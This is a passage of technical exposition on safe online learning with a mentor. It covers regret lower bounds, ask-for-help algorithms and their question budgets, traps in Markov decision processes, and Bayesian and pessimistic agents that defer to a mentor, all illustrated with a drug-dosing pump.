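Even with a mentor and local generalization, no learner can meet both demands for every mentor policy. Plaut and colleagues proved that any learner with sublinear queries has unbounded regret in the worst case. Their proof uses policies that switch between two actions many times along the scale. A policy with a single dose limit switches only once, so suppose instead that a number between 0 and 1 summarizes a patient's record and the pump must choose between drug A and drug B.

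The proof divides the scale into f equal sections and flips a coin for each one to decide which drug is safe there. The safe drug has a payoff of 1 throughout the section. The other drug's payoff is also 1 at the two edges, but it falls to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. Because both drugs have the same payoff at every edge, the safe drug can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The coin flips are independent, so an answer about one section gives no information about any other.

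Now take a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 1,000 queries and L = 1, with inputs drawn uniformly at random:

1. The queries reach at most 1,000 sections, so at least 9,000 sections never receive one. About 900,000 of the inputs fall in those sections.
2. The pump can only guess there, so it chooses the wrong drug in about half of these rounds, or 450,000.
3. A wrong choice carries an average risk of L/(4f), which is 1 in 40,000. The risks add up to 450,000/40,000 = 11.25.
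4. The chance of getting through all million rounds is about e^−11.25, or 1.3 in 100,000.

The mentor, who knows the safe drug in every section, is certain to get through. No single choice by the pump is reckless, since the worst one has a risk of only 1 in 20,000. The proof uses looser constants, so for these numbers it would guarantee only that the chance of survival is at most about 50%, but it establishes the same limit as T grows.

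The number of sections has to be large enough that the pump can't query them all, but small enough that each mistake still does significant harm. The table repeats the calculation for other values of f, still with a million rounds, 1,000 queries and L = 1. It assumes that each query is about a different section.

| Sections | Share without a query | Highest risk from one wrong choice | Chance of surviving all rounds |
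|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50% | 1 in 4,000 | less than 1 in a trillion |
| 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 20,000 | 1.3 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 99% | 1 in 200,000 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1 in 2 million | 88% |

With as many sections as rounds, even a pump that was wrong every time would survive with probability at least about e^(−L/2), or 61% for L = 1. For the general proof, Plaut and colleagues set f to about √(QT), where Q is the number of queries. If Q grows more slowly than T, f eventually far exceeds Q but remains far below T. By the same arithmetic as above, the regret is then about (L/8) · √(T/Q), which grows without limit. The coin flips only show that a bad arrangement exists, because if the average arrangement is this dangerous, at least one arrangement must be too.

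The theorem rules out several remedies that help in the ordinary game. The inputs in the proof are independent and uniformly distributed, so assuming independence or smoothness does not help the learner. The payoffs stay the same in every round, and the result holds even if the learner knows L and receives all the inputs in advance. For policies this complicated, the learner can keep the risk down only by continuing to ask in a fixed share of rounds, however long the system has been running.

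The class of policies in the proof has VC dimension f, since the two drugs can be assigned to the sections in every possible way, and f has to grow with T. The theorem therefore does not apply to a hospital that can justify a simpler class, such as policies set by a single limit on a dose scale. Plaut and colleagues show that a learner can meet both demands if the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension with smooth inputs. They leave open whether finite VC dimension is enough when an adversary chooses the exact inputs, although it is enough for thresholds in their model.

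### When one mistake is fatal

A simple policy class does not guarantee safety without local generalization. Plaut and colleagues prove this for intervals, which have a VC dimension of only 2, when inputs are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Suppose the drug has a minimum useful dose and a maximum safe one, and any departure from the pharmacist's decision, even refusing an acceptable dose, is certain to kill. Every payoff is then 1 or 0, and a single mistake makes the product of the payoffs zero.

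The adversary divides the scale into f sections and picks one at random as the acceptable range. With a million requests, 1,000 queries and 100,000 sections, the queries find the acceptable range with probability at most 1%. About ten requests are expected to fall inside it, and the chance that none does is below 0.005%. If the pump refuses every dose in the sections it hasn't queried, its first refusal of an acceptable dose is fatal. If it accepts a dose in one of those sections, it is right with probability about 1 in 99,000. Either way, a death occurs with probability about 99%. As T grows, an adversary that sets f to about √(QT) can push this probability towards 1 against any learner whose number of queries grows sublinearly in T.

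This learning problem is easy by ordinary standards, even though the first mistake is fatal. A pump that refuses everything makes about ten mistakes in a million rounds, an error rate of 0.001%.

Local generalization would make the same ten mistakes nearly harmless. Every dose in such a narrow range is within 0.000005 of a dose that the pharmacist would refuse. With L = 1, a wrong refusal therefore has a risk of at most 1 in 200,000, and ten have a combined risk of at most 1 in 20,000. The payoffs in the proof violate local generalization for every value of L, because they jump from 1 to 0 at the edge of the range.

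The theorem does not show that every class needs local generalization. With a single limit and independent requests, the pump from the previous section that queries whenever its answer is uncertain never makes a mistake, so the severity of a mistake doesn't matter. It makes at most about 28 queries on average in a million rounds.

Other assumptions might replace local generalization. Plaut and colleagues mention Bayesian inference, in which the learner starts with probabilities for the possible environments and updates them as it learns. They avoided it because the calculations are often intractable and the true environment has to be among the possibilities considered, but they think it is too early to abandon the approach. The designer of a pump with an unknown acceptable range needs more than a low error rate in trials to show either that small dosing errors do only small harm or that the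 pharmacist's answers settle the remaining cases in some other way.

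## Building a learner that asks a mentor, and budgeting its questions

If the mentor's policy comes from a simple enough class and small dosing errors do only small harm, a learner can achieve both subconstant regret and sublinear queries, as the previous section required. Plaut and colleagues gave a first algorithm for this in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* and later a more general one in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Both algorithms run an ordinary online learner and override it when a case is unfamiliar.

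### The algorithm

In the later version, the designer first chooses an expected number of random questions, k, and a distance, ε. Each round then goes as follows:

1. A request arrives, and the online learner proposes an action.
2. The pump searches its record of earlier answers for the closest request on which the pharmacist took the proposed action.
3. If that request is more than ε away, or if there is none, the pump asks the pharmacist, does what the pharmacist would do, and adds the request and the answer to its record.
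4. Otherwise, the pump takes the proposed action.
5. In every round, the pump also tosses a coin that lands heads with probability k/T. On heads, it obtains the pharmacist's answer to the current request and the online learner updates on it. On tails, the learner stays as it is.

Suppose ε is 0.001, and the pharmacist has accepted a dose of 0.3200 and refused one of 0.3300. Someone now requests 0.3204. If the learner proposes to accept, the pump accepts without asking, because the accepted dose is 0.0004 away, which is within ε. If the learner proposes to refuse, the pump asks, because the refused dose is 0.0096 away, which is more than ε. The nearby accepted dose can't justify a refusal, because local generalization only covers copying what the pharmacist did.

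Any online learner with a guarantee under full feedback can make the proposals. For 1,000 possible limits, the learner could be the halving algorithm, and for a class of finite Littlestone dimension, it could be SOA. For a class of finite VC dimension with smooth inputs, Plaut and colleagues use a weighted vote among a finite set of policies that approximates the class. The pump proposes to accept with a probability equal to the accepting policies' share of the total weight. After each random question, it takes every policy that disagreed with the pharmacist and divides its weight by e (about 2.7).

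Because the pump never observes its payoffs, the same run satisfies the guarantee for every kind of harm that obeys local generalization, such as death and kidney damage. If the pump must choose among five drugs instead of accepting or refusing, it can run five copies of the algorithm, one for each drug, to predict whether the pharmacist would choose that drug. This multiplies the bounds on questions and regret by five.

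### Limiting the number of mistakes

Theorists call learning from a limited number of labels label-efficient prediction. When a learner picks the labels at random, as in step 5, a short argument limits its mistakes. In the rounds where the coin lands heads, the learner plays the ordinary prediction game, but for about k rounds instead of T. If its mistake bound is d, at most d of its proposals in those rounds are wrong. The adversary has to choose each request before the coin toss, so these rounds are a fair sample of the whole run. The expected number of wrong proposals in all T rounds is therefore at most

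d · T/k

For the halving pump with 1,000 possible limits, a million requests, d = 9 and k = 31,623 (the value Plaut and colleagues' formula gives for one dimension), the bound is 285 wrong proposals. An adversary that finds a dose on which the learner is wrong can repeat it until a random question exposes the error, which takes about 32 rounds on average, and it can do this nine times.

The earlier algorithm relies on a weaker bound from *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024), which for N policies is 2 · ln N · (T/k)². With the same numbers, that bound allows about 13,800 wrong proposals beyond those of the best policy, but it holds even if no policy fits every answer. *Safe Learning* gets its much lower figure by assuming realizability, here meaning that the designer knows a policy class and the pharmacist follows one fixed policy from it.

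A hospital violates that assumption if, for example, two pharmacists disagree about doses between 0.31 and 0.33. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) gives a lower bound for this case when labels are limited. If the losses vary enough from round to round, a learner that sees labels only after acting has regret of at least order T · √(ln N / k). Ignoring constants, that is about 15,000 more errors than the best policy makes in the example. If the hospital changes its dosing guideline, the designer also has to clear the record and restart the learner, because the old answers reflect the old guideline.

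Random questions seem wasteful, since many of them concern doses that the pump has long since learned. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) studies a learner that adapts its probability of asking. In simulations with 50,000 rounds and 225 prediction rules, its regret was only slightly higher than that of a learner that saw every label, with far fewer labels collected. However, a designer can't simply add this method to the pump and keep the guarantee, because the proof needs the coin flip to be independent of the request.

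A safer way to ask fewer questions is to let the learner also update on the answers from step 3. The general proof doesn't cover this, but the bound still holds for halving and SOA because additional correct answers can only remove rules from the list. The learner therefore still makes at most d wrong proposals in rounds where the coin lands heads.

### Limiting the cost of each mistake

When the pump acts on a wrong proposal, the distance test ensures that the pharmacist took the same action for some request at most ε away. By local generalization, the pump's payoff is then at most Lε below the pharmacist's. With L = 1 and ε = 0.001, each mistake adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk. Multiplying this by the number of wrong proposals bounds the regret:

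regret ≤ L · ε · d · T/k

For the halving pump, this is 0.285. If the pharmacist is perfectly safe, the pump has at least a 75% chance of handling a million requests without a catastrophe.

This step assumes that the pump measures distance perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which nobody has. Some measurement errors matter little. For example, if every measured distance is half the true one, each mistake does twice as much harm. It is much worse if the test sometimes takes a completely unfamiliar case for a familiar one. Suppose that the test misses 1% of the wrong proposals that should lead to a question, and that acting on any it misses is fatal. With 285 wrong proposals, the expected number of fatal errors is up to 2.85, ten times the entire regret bound of 0.285. The miss rate would have to be below 0.1% for these errors to add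 less than the bound itself. A later section covers how well real detectors perform.

### Limiting the number of questions

The distance test could in principle lead to endless questions, so the proof has to show that the pump eventually stops asking. Plaut and colleagues point out that it isn't enough to count how many requests more than ε apart fit on the scale, because the pump can also ask about a request that is close to an earlier one. Suppose the pharmacist has accepted 0.3000 and a request for 0.3001 arrives. If the learner wrongly proposes to refuse it and the nearest refused dose is more than ε away, the pump asks again, although it already has an answer for almost the same dose.

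They therefore separate the questions by whether the learner's proposal was right:

- Questions after a wrong proposal can't outnumber the wrong proposals, so the expected number is at most 285.
- Suppose that the proposal was right in two such rounds and that the pharmacist took the same action in both. If the two requests were within ε of each other, the first answer would have let the pump act on the second request without asking. These requests are therefore more than ε apart for each action. With ε = 0.001, at most 1,000 of them fit between 0 and 1, which makes 2,000 for the two actions.

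Together with the 31,623 random questions, the pump asks at most about 33,900 questions on average, or 3.4% of rounds.

The general algorithm is a poor choice for this pump, because a pump that asks whenever the surviving limits disagree needs at most 999 questions and never makes a mistake. The algorithm is useful for classes in which the surviving rules disagree about almost every new input, so a learner that must never err has to ask almost every time.

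With n attributes, the number of requests that can all lie more than ε apart is of order (1/ε)^n. This exponential growth in n is the main reason the method asks the mentor so many questions.

### The guarantee and its two versions

*Safe Learning* sets k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). For a policy class with finite Littlestone dimension, or with finite VC dimension and smooth inputs, regret is then at most of order

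L · T^(−1/(2n+2)) · (d · log T + 1/σ)

where d is the relevant dimension and the term 1/σ applies only to smooth inputs. The share of rounds with a question is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), multiplied by a factor that depends on d, σ and the spread of the inputs.

*Avoiding Catastrophe* has slightly lower regret but asks considerably more. The table ignores constants and logarithms, and the examples are for a million rounds.

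| | *Avoiding Catastrophe* | *Safe Learning* |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds with a question | T^(−1/(4n+2)) | T^(−1/(2n+2)) |
| The same in one dimension | 10% | 3% |
| Regret | T^(−1/(2n+1)) | T^(−1/(2n+2)) |
| The same in one dimension | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Effect of d and σ on regret | d/σ | d + 1/σ |

The regret figures use two definitions. Plaut and colleagues originally defined regret as the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's, while *Safe Learning* uses the difference between the logarithms of those chances, as in the previous section. With a perfectly safe mentor, the two definitions nearly agree when regret is small, but the original one makes almost any learner look good if even the mentor is unlikely to survive.

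The logarithmic bound has an extra factor of 1/μ₀, where μ₀ is the lowest payoff any action can have. If some action is certain to kill, μ₀ is 0 and the theorem as stated gives no bound. But the proof uses only the payoffs of actions the pump takes. With a perfectly safe pharmacist, these never fall below 1 − Lε, so the factor is almost exactly 1.

Smooth inputs make the guarantee much weaker at realistic horizons. With σ = 0.01 and d = 1, the formula gives a regret bound of about 3.5 for a million requests, which corresponds to a survival probability of 3%. Choosing a learner that suits the class can improve this. The midpoint pump makes at most 23 expected mistakes in 31,623 smooth rounds, which lowers the regret bound to about 0.7.

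The algorithm also has to know T, because it uses T to set both k and ε. Plaut and colleagues propose the usual remedy, the doubling trick, which restarts the algorithm with horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The share of questions still falls, but total regret can't go to zero, because regret from the early, less cautious runs stays in the total. A hospital that doesn't know how long it will use the pump could instead start with a long horizon and double from there. In one dimension, with a finite Littlestone dimension, the regret bounds of all the runs then add up to at most 6.3 times the first run's bound.

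### How many questions to budget for

Suppose the hospital processes 1,000 requests a day, so that a million requests take a little under three years. Ignoring constants, the later rates give this budget:

| Dimensions | Share of rounds with a question, T = 1,000,000 | Questions per day | Horizon needed for a 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 32 | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 53% | 534 | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 934 | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

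A pharmacist could manage 32 questions a day. A pump that uses ten attributes would leave more than half of its decisions to the staff. Even the one-dimensional pump would need 274 years to reach a horizon of 10⁸ at this rate of requests. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

The general theorem lets the designer choose k and ε, which can give a stronger guarantee for about the same number of questions. Cutting k in half to about 16,800 and reducing ε to 0.00012 raises the halving pump's question total only from 33,900 to about 34,000. Its regret bound falls from 0.285 to 0.064, so the guaranteed chance of survival rises from 75% to 94%. The bound improves because the questions are split roughly equally between random checks and unfamiliar cases, whereas the published formula uses nearly all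 of them for random checks.

Applying the same idea to the exponents lets the share of questions shrink almost as fast as T^(−1/(n+1)) while regret still approaches zero. In ten dimensions, the share for a million requests would fall from 53% to a little over 28%, and the number of requests needed to reach a 1% share would fall from 10⁴⁴ to somewhat more than 10²².

In high dimensions, the constants matter more than any such tuning. If each of ten attributes runs from 0 to 1, the formula sets ε to 0.285 for a million rounds. A grid with a spacing of one third has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, points, and any two of them are more than 0.285 apart. An adversary could request a different grid point each time, and the pump would have to ask in every round, so the 53% in the table understates the worst case.

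Ordinary patients are less varied than that. Only requests that arrive count in the packing argument, so if a hospital's patients fall into a few thousand tight clusters, the distance test would trigger few questions, however many attributes the pump records. Past cases would help too. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the learner a set of examples before it starts, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking. A designer with an archive of pharmacists' decisions could estimate the budget by running the distance test over it and counting how often the pump would have asked.

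All these budgets are averages. If the hospital imposes a hard cap, after which the pump has to act alone, the extra risk depends on how likely the pump is to reach the cap. Plaut and colleagues show that for an algorithm with g expected questions, a cap of √(gT) adds at most √(g/T) to regret as they first defined it. With 33,900 expected questions, the cap would be about 184,000 questions and would add at most about 0.18 to regret.

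### Splitting buckets to learn a continuous limit

The guarantee so far doesn't cover the pump's original problem, in which the limit may be any number between 0 and 1 and an adversary chooses the exact doses, because continuous thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension. Plaut and colleagues solve this case with a different algorithm, which has no online learner and needs no policy class:

1. Divide the scale into g buckets of equal width.
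2. Ask about the first request in each bucket and copy the answer for later requests in it.
3. When a bucket has handled T/g requests, split it in half. If one half contains no earlier question, ask about the next request that falls there.

For a million requests and g = T^0.6, there are about 3,981 buckets, each 0.00025 wide, and each bucket can handle about 251 requests before it splits. In nearly all of them, every dose is safe or every dose is unsafe, so copying is always right. Only the bucket that contains the limit can lead to mistakes. If the adversary sends all its requests there, the pump makes at most 251 mistakes before the bucket splits, each with an added risk of at most 0.00025 when L = 1. After the split, the pump can make 251 more in the half that contains the limit, but at half the risk, and so on. The total risk is at most

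251 · 0.00025 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) ≈ 0.126

The published theorem is for any one-dimensional policy with at most K segments, meaning stretches of the scale on which the mentor always takes the same action. A single dose limit gives two. For inputs that span a range of length D, the algorithm asks at most (D + 4) · g questions, and its regret, by the original definition, is at most 2LKT/g². With g = T^c, the share of questions and the regret both approach zero for any c between 0.5 and 1. For the pump, this gives:

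| c | Most questions | Highest regret | Lowest chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 20,000 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.75 | about 158,000 | 0.004 | 99.6% |

The last column assumes a perfectly safe pharmacist. If a hospital can spare a pharmacist to answer 158 questions a day instead of 20, about eight times as many, the regret bound falls by a factor of 63.

Both bounds are loose for this pump. With only one boundary between segments, regret is half the published figure, as calculated above. The bound on questions is also too high, because each split leaves the old answer in one half and so leads to at most one new question. For c = 0.6, a million requests allow about 3,981 splits, and adding the first question in each original bucket brings the total to at most about 8,000 questions. For c = 0.75, the total is at most about 63,000.

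Even 8,000 questions is far more than the pump that asks whenever it is uncertain would need if requests are independent, which is about 28 on average. Under the midpoint attack, however, that pump would have to ask in every round. A designer who expects ordinary requests but can't rule out an attacker could start with the simpler pump and switch to bucket splitting if it asks too many questions.

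The algorithm also works for a range of acceptable doses, which has three segments. It gives no protection when there are very many segments, as in the proof that no learner can meet both demands for every policy. With 10,000 segments and c = 0.75, for example, the regret bound is 20, but regret is a difference between two probabilities and can never exceed 1.

Bucket splitting needs a mentor who makes no mistakes even more than the main algorithm does. Suppose a pharmacist accepts a dose of 0.500 although the limit is 0.320. The pump then accepts about 250 more requests in that bucket, each with a risk of up to 18%, and keeps the wrong answer in one half of the bucket after the split. In the main algorithm, a wrong recorded answer causes harm only if the online learner also proposes the wrong action nearby. A hospital that uses bucket splitting should have a second person confirm each answer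 before the pump copies it.

### Finite VC dimension against an adversary

Plaut and colleagues left open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough when the adversary chooses exact inputs, and no later work appears to have settled this.

The main algorithm can't settle this question because its proof starts from a bound on wrong proposals, and no such bound exists if the Littlestone dimension is infinite. Bucket splitting avoids counting mistakes, but it uses the order of points on a line, where the pump only has to find a few boundary points. In two or more dimensions, the boundary between "accept" and "refuse" is a curve or a surface that can pass through a very large number of buckets.

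The closest result comes from Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*. They keep the adversary but compare the learner with a weaker reference. A rule counts as wrong in a round if it would mislabel any input within a distance γ of the real one. Measured against the best rule under this stricter count, the learner's excess mistakes are at most

√(T · d · ln(e · C/d))

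where d is the VC dimension and C is the number of balls of radius γ needed to cover the input space. For the pump with γ = 0.001, C is 500, and over a million requests the bound is about 2,700.

The midpoint attack makes this guarantee empty. Nearly all of its requests are within γ of the limit, so even the true rule counts as wrong in nearly every round, and the guarantee allows the learner to be wrong just as often. But local generalization limits the harm from these mistakes. If a dose is within γ of the limit, the pharmacist would take the opposite action for some dose about γ away, so the wrong action does at most about Lγ of harm. The two ideas might therefore work together. However, Montasser and colleagues don't consider mentors or irreparable errors, and a learner could still use up its permitted mistakes on requests far from the limit.

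A similar question is open for attackers who insert requests among ordinary ones. Yu and Blanchard think it is natural to expect that the VC dimension also determines what is learnable when the attacker adapts. Until someone proves a comparable result for mentors, a designer with a class of finite VC dimension has to justify assuming that inputs are smooth, show that the Littlestone dimension is also finite, or reduce the problem to one dimension with few segments.

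### Asking without a distance measure

A Bayesian learner can work without the distance measure or the policy class. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that starts with probabilities for a wide range of possible environments. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it considers rewards far below zero possible. After a long run of good rewards, it expects familiar behavior to go well, while anything new offers little gain and might bring a huge loss. If the value it predicts for its best plan falls to −1 or lower, a mentor takes over until the prediction recovers.

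The agent also hands control to a mentor at random, so that it can discover good strategies it would never try on its own. In round t, it does so with probability t^(−1/3), and the mentor keeps control for a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of t. The share of time under mentor control eventually approaches zero, but more slowly the further ahead the agent plans. Around the millionth round, these random periods would take up about 19% of the time if the agent values each future round 10% less than the one before, and about 70% if it values each one 1% less.

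Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's performance approaches that of its best mentor, judged from whatever situation the agent is in. As the previous section explained, an agent could cause a catastrophe and still meet that standard, so they also prove a safety theorem. When acting on its own, the agent never causes an event for the first time if a sufficiently short program can recognize that event. For example, it will never make the pump deliver more than 0.8 unless a mentor has already done so. The theorem doesn't cover harm that takes a long program to recognize, such as a rare interaction between several drugs, and it gives no figure for the overall chance of survival.

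Like other Bayesian learners, the agent needs the true environment to be among those it considers possible, and no computer can carry out the calculations its most general form requires. The distance test is therefore far easier to build for a designer who can define a meaningful distance between patients. That designer can also check its record for pairs of similar cases that the pharmacist treated differently.

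## When actions change what comes next

The guarantees so far compare the pump with the pharmacist on the same requests. That is fair as long as the pump's decisions don't affect later requests, but a dose changes the patient. If an early overdose damages the patient's kidneys, every later request is for a sicker patient than the pharmacist would have treated. The pump has then done badly overall, even if it handles those later requests well.

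The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). In each round the world is in some state, and the learner chooses an action. The state and action determine a reward between 0 and 1 and the probability of each possible next state. The reward measures how well the round went, for example whether the patient's blood sugar stayed in the healthy range, whereas the payoff in the catastrophe model was the chance of avoiding catastrophe in a round.

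An MDP may contain traps, which are states with poor rewards that the learner can never leave. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studied a milder case, in which an agent can leave an irreversible state with outside help. For example, a robot arm that has pushed an object off a table needs someone to put it back. The agent learned to detect and avoid such states, called for help if it entered one anyway, and needed fewer interventions than existing methods. Outside help can't reverse a patient's death, so the pump has to ask before it acts.

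### Comparing two paths

With traps, a fair measure of regret has to let the mentor and the learner each run from the same starting state and follow their own paths:

regret = (mentor's expected total reward on its own path) − (learner's expected total reward on its own path)

Suppose the learner enters a trap with zero reward in the first of 1,000 rounds, while the mentor avoids it and earns 1 in every round. The regret is at least 999. If we compared their actions only in the states the learner visits, the regret would be at most 1, because every action in the trap earns 0.

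Some theorists measure a learner's regret only from its current position. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that sufficiently general algorithms with sublinear regret by such a measure eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

Plaut and colleagues prove that their algorithm from the previous section, without any change, also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in an MDP with traps. Their earlier paper had covered only the avoidance of catastrophe. The proof splits regret into two parts:

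- State-based regret is the reward lost because the learner reaches worse states. It compares the mentor's rewards on its own path with the rewards that the mentor's actions would earn in the states the learner visits.
- Action-based regret is the reward lost because the learner acts worse than the mentor would in those same states.

For the pump, state-based regret is the loss from having a sicker patient, and action-based regret is the loss from treating that patient less well than the pharmacist would.

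Let R be the bound on the learner's total regret in the catastrophe model, using the sum of payoffs. Action-based regret is at most R if the reward satisfies local generalization, because the proof can treat the reward as a payoff. State-based regret takes more work:

1. For each round, consider the largest difference, over all sets of states, between the mentor's and the learner's probability of being in that set. Call it the gap. It starts at zero, since both begin in the same state.
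2. The gap grows only when the learner's action leads to different next states than the mentor's action would from the same state.
3. Pick any set of states for each round, and define the payoff of an action as the probability that the next state lies in that set. If the transitions satisfy local generalization, so does this payoff. The catastrophe bound therefore applies, and the total growth of the gap is at most R.
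4. The gap is thus at most R in every round. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner's worse states cost at most R per round, or T · R in total.

The third step works because, as noted in the previous section, one run satisfies the catastrophe bound for every admissible payoff at once. This includes payoffs defined only for the proof, so leaving any valuable set of states can count as a catastrophe.

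Adding the two parts gives

regret ≤ (T + 1) · R

This is why the catastrophe model needed subconstant regret. If R is 0.1 for every horizon, the learner may lose 10% of the achievable reward however long it runs. If R grows like √T, the bound exceeds the total reward available and is useless. The lost share approaches zero only if R does.

If the reward doesn't satisfy local generalization, a second version of the theorem replaces the bound on action-based regret with the expected number of wrong actions, since each wrong action reduces the reward in its own round by at most 1. For the halving pump with a million requests, the previous section gave R = 0.285 and at most 285 wrong proposals. Dropping the assumption about rewards therefore adds about 285 to a regret bound of about 285,000.

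### A pump with one trap

Suppose a pump serves one patient for 1,000 rounds. Each round with a living patient earns a reward of 1 if the pump acts correctly, and death is a trap with zero reward. The pharmacist would never cause a death. The pump copies the pharmacist in every round except one, in which it accepts a dose slightly above the limit. That mistake lowers the round's reward to 0.99 and carries a 1% risk of death.

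The regret in the catastrophe model is 0.01 whenever the mistake occurs, so the theorem bounds the MDP regret by 1,001 × 0.01 = 10.01. The actual loss depends on the timing:

| Round of the mistake | Action-based regret | State-based regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 9.99 | 10.00 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 5.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

If a mistake comes in the first round, it puts the 999 later rounds at risk, and the bound is almost exact. A comparison on the pump's own states would give 0.01 in all three cases and leave out nearly all of the damage from an early mistake.

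The theorem's bound can be far too high when the damage is temporary. If the overdose only made the patient ill for five rounds, the same 1% risk would add at most about 0.06 to the expected loss, but the bound would still be 10.01. The bound allows for a trap after every mistake because the learner doesn't know which mistakes lead to one.

### Rates and assumptions

With the settings from the previous section, regret is at most of order

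L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d · log T + 1/σ)

where n, d and σ have the same meanings as before. This is T times the earlier bound on catastrophe regret, so the lost share of reward shrinks just as slowly as the share of rounds with a question. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite state spaces in which the learner can recover from every error. Once a mentor is available, then, traps need not make the exponent worse.

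The assumption about transitions is much stronger than the earlier one about risk. Local generalization now requires that copying the mentor's action from a nearby state barely changes the probabilities of all next states, including harmless ones. This holds if the pump's decision affects later rounds only through the risk of death, but it fails if the state includes the drug level in the patient's blood. Suppose the pharmacist accepts a dose of 0.320 and refuses one of 0.321. Accepting 0.321 raises the drug level and refusing doesn't, so the two actions lead to entirely different states, even if both are safe. Since the two requests are only 0.001 apart, L would have to be at least 1,000, and the regret bound would exceed the total reward available.

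A designer might respond by leaving the drug level out of the state, but that can violate another assumption, Plaut and colleagues' requirement that the learner observe the full state. If a drug accumulates in the body, two identical requests can carry very different risks, and a pump that receives only the requested dose can't distinguish them. Adding the accumulated dose as a second attribute solves this problem, but it increases the number of questions and may make L very large.

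Smoothness also means something different in an MDP, because the environment produces the inputs. A dead patient stays dead with probability 1, so the baseline distribution must give the dead state probability at least σ. A uniform baseline on a continuous scale fails here, as it did for popular round-number doses. A policy class with finite Littlestone dimension, such as 1,000 possible limits, can be learned without smooth inputs.

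### Doing better than a safe mentor

Plaut and colleagues' learner is designed only to match the mentor. If the pharmacist always uses a safe but mediocre drug, the pump will too. Kosoy's method, delegative reinforcement learning, can do better because it uses the mentor mainly to learn which actions are safe.

The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses. Each one describes both how the world responds to actions and how the mentor (Kosoy's "advisor") behaves. The agent knows how good each state is, but not how to reach the good ones. It then works as follows:

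1. At the start of each interval, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans the best policy for that hypothesis.
2. In each round, it takes the planned action only if, under every hypothesis still on the list, the mentor would sometimes take that action in the current state. Otherwise it delegates, and the mentor acts.
3. It updates its beliefs on everything it observes and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a cut-off η.

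Suppose drug B is safe but mediocre. Under one hypothesis, drug A is excellent and the pharmacist uses it 10% of the time. Under the other, drug A is lethal and the pharmacist never uses it. When the agent wants to try drug A, it delegates to the pharmacist. If the pharmacist uses drug A, that refutes the second hypothesis, and the agent can give drug A every time from then on. Each time the pharmacist uses drug B instead, the first hypothesis becomes less likely. Starting from equal odds and with η = 1%, the agent discards that hypothesis after 44 such delegations.

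The agent learns something each time it delegates, because the surviving hypotheses differ on what the mentor might do. The agent starts with only ln N units of uncertainty, so it can't delegate forever.

In every state, the mentor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take a long-term optimal action with at least some small probability ε. Under these conditions, the agent's regret relative to the *best possible* policy approaches zero as the agent plans further ahead. Always asking the mentor gives zero regret relative to the mentor, but it can be a bad strategy here because the mentor may rarely choose the best action.

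Kosoy measures the horizon by a discount factor γ, so each round counts γ times as much as the one before. An agent with γ = 0.999999 looks roughly a million rounds ahead. Regret, as a share of the achievable reward, is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), or about 3% for this agent, and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4), or about 32.

These figures leave out large factors. The worst-case regret bound also grows with N^1.5. With ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, the bound is uninformative until the horizon reaches about 28 million rounds, even ignoring a constant and the loss from nonfatal errors. With 1,000 hypotheses, one for each possible dose limit, the required horizon is about 10²⁰. The bound alone wouldn't justify using such an agent, though the agent may do far better than its bound.

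When the agent discards unlikely hypotheses, it may also discard the true one and then take an action that only the true one would have ruled out. The probability of ever discarding the true hypothesis is at most (N − 1) · η. With 100 hypotheses and a cut-off of η = 0.1%, this bound is 9.9%. A lower cut-off reduces this risk but allows more delegations.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

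A finite list of hypotheses poorly suits an environment that nobody can describe in advance. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list, which can include every world that a computer program could simulate. They also don't require the world to have a simple state, so the next observation may depend on the agent's whole history.

The agent ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability reaches β, say 95%. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case expected reward across those models is highest.

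To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers to the mentor if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the mentor's value is 0.8, the agent's worst-case value is 0.6, and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 10%. It also defers whenever its own worst-case value is zero.

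Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. They also prove a safety theorem similar to the one for the Bayesian agent in the previous section. If a program of limited complexity could recognize an event that has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, even if the designer doesn't know what the event is.

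The proof uses an imaginary world that is identical to the real one until the event happens and gives zero reward from then on. As long as the event hasn't happened, no observation can distinguish the two worlds, so the imaginary world's probability stays a fixed fraction of the real one's. If β is high enough, the agent always takes the imaginary world into account. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers.

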